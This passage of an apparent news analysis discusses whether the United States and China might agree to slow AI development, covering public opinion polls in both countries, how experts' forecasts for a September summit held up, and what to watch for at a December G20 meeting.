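Helen Toner, who directs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing it what American laboratories are observing. She considers the attack on Hugging Face the most visceral evidence so far. A technical briefing on that incident might convince Chinese engineers that the same thing could happen to them. It would cause Washington some embarrassment but give away little of its lead.

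### What the public wants

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. That gives an American president some room to slow down without losing popularity. The poll didn't measure how many would still want a slower pace if China refused to join. Trump's argument about winning is aimed at people with doubts about slowing down alone.

Much less is known about opinion in China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of many countries, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about products, and somebody who likes an AI assistant may still fear superintelligence. Zhang found a sceptical reaction to American warnings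 among Chinese internet users in September, which is consistent with the Ipsos result, but people who comment on technology posts are even less typical of the country than the Ipsos sample.

Public enthusiasm for AI matters less in China because it has no competitive elections, and Xi could accept a limit without winning a vote on it. But that enthusiasm means he faces little visible public pressure to seek a limit, whereas an American president might face such pressure.

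### What the forecasts got right

Experts who made predictions before the September summit were mostly right. Forlini's sources correctly expected no slowdown. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said any agreement was "a long way" off, because the two governments hadn't settled basic matters such as which models to test and how. George Chen expected them to discuss keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals, and Wang's later account was similar. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University doubted that they would get beyond a statement of principles, which was slightly too pessimistic, since they also agreed to set up a channel.

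None of these forecasters gave a probability, so we can't tell whether they thought a slowdown had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to prepare for a slowdown. The forecasters were also predicting the outcome of a single meeting between two particular presidents, which is much easier than forecasting the next five years.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. Tariffs are likely to take up much of the meeting. On AI, the modest results to look for are a Chinese text that repeats the rule on military decisions, a list of incidents that either side must report, and a date for the officials in the dialogue to meet.
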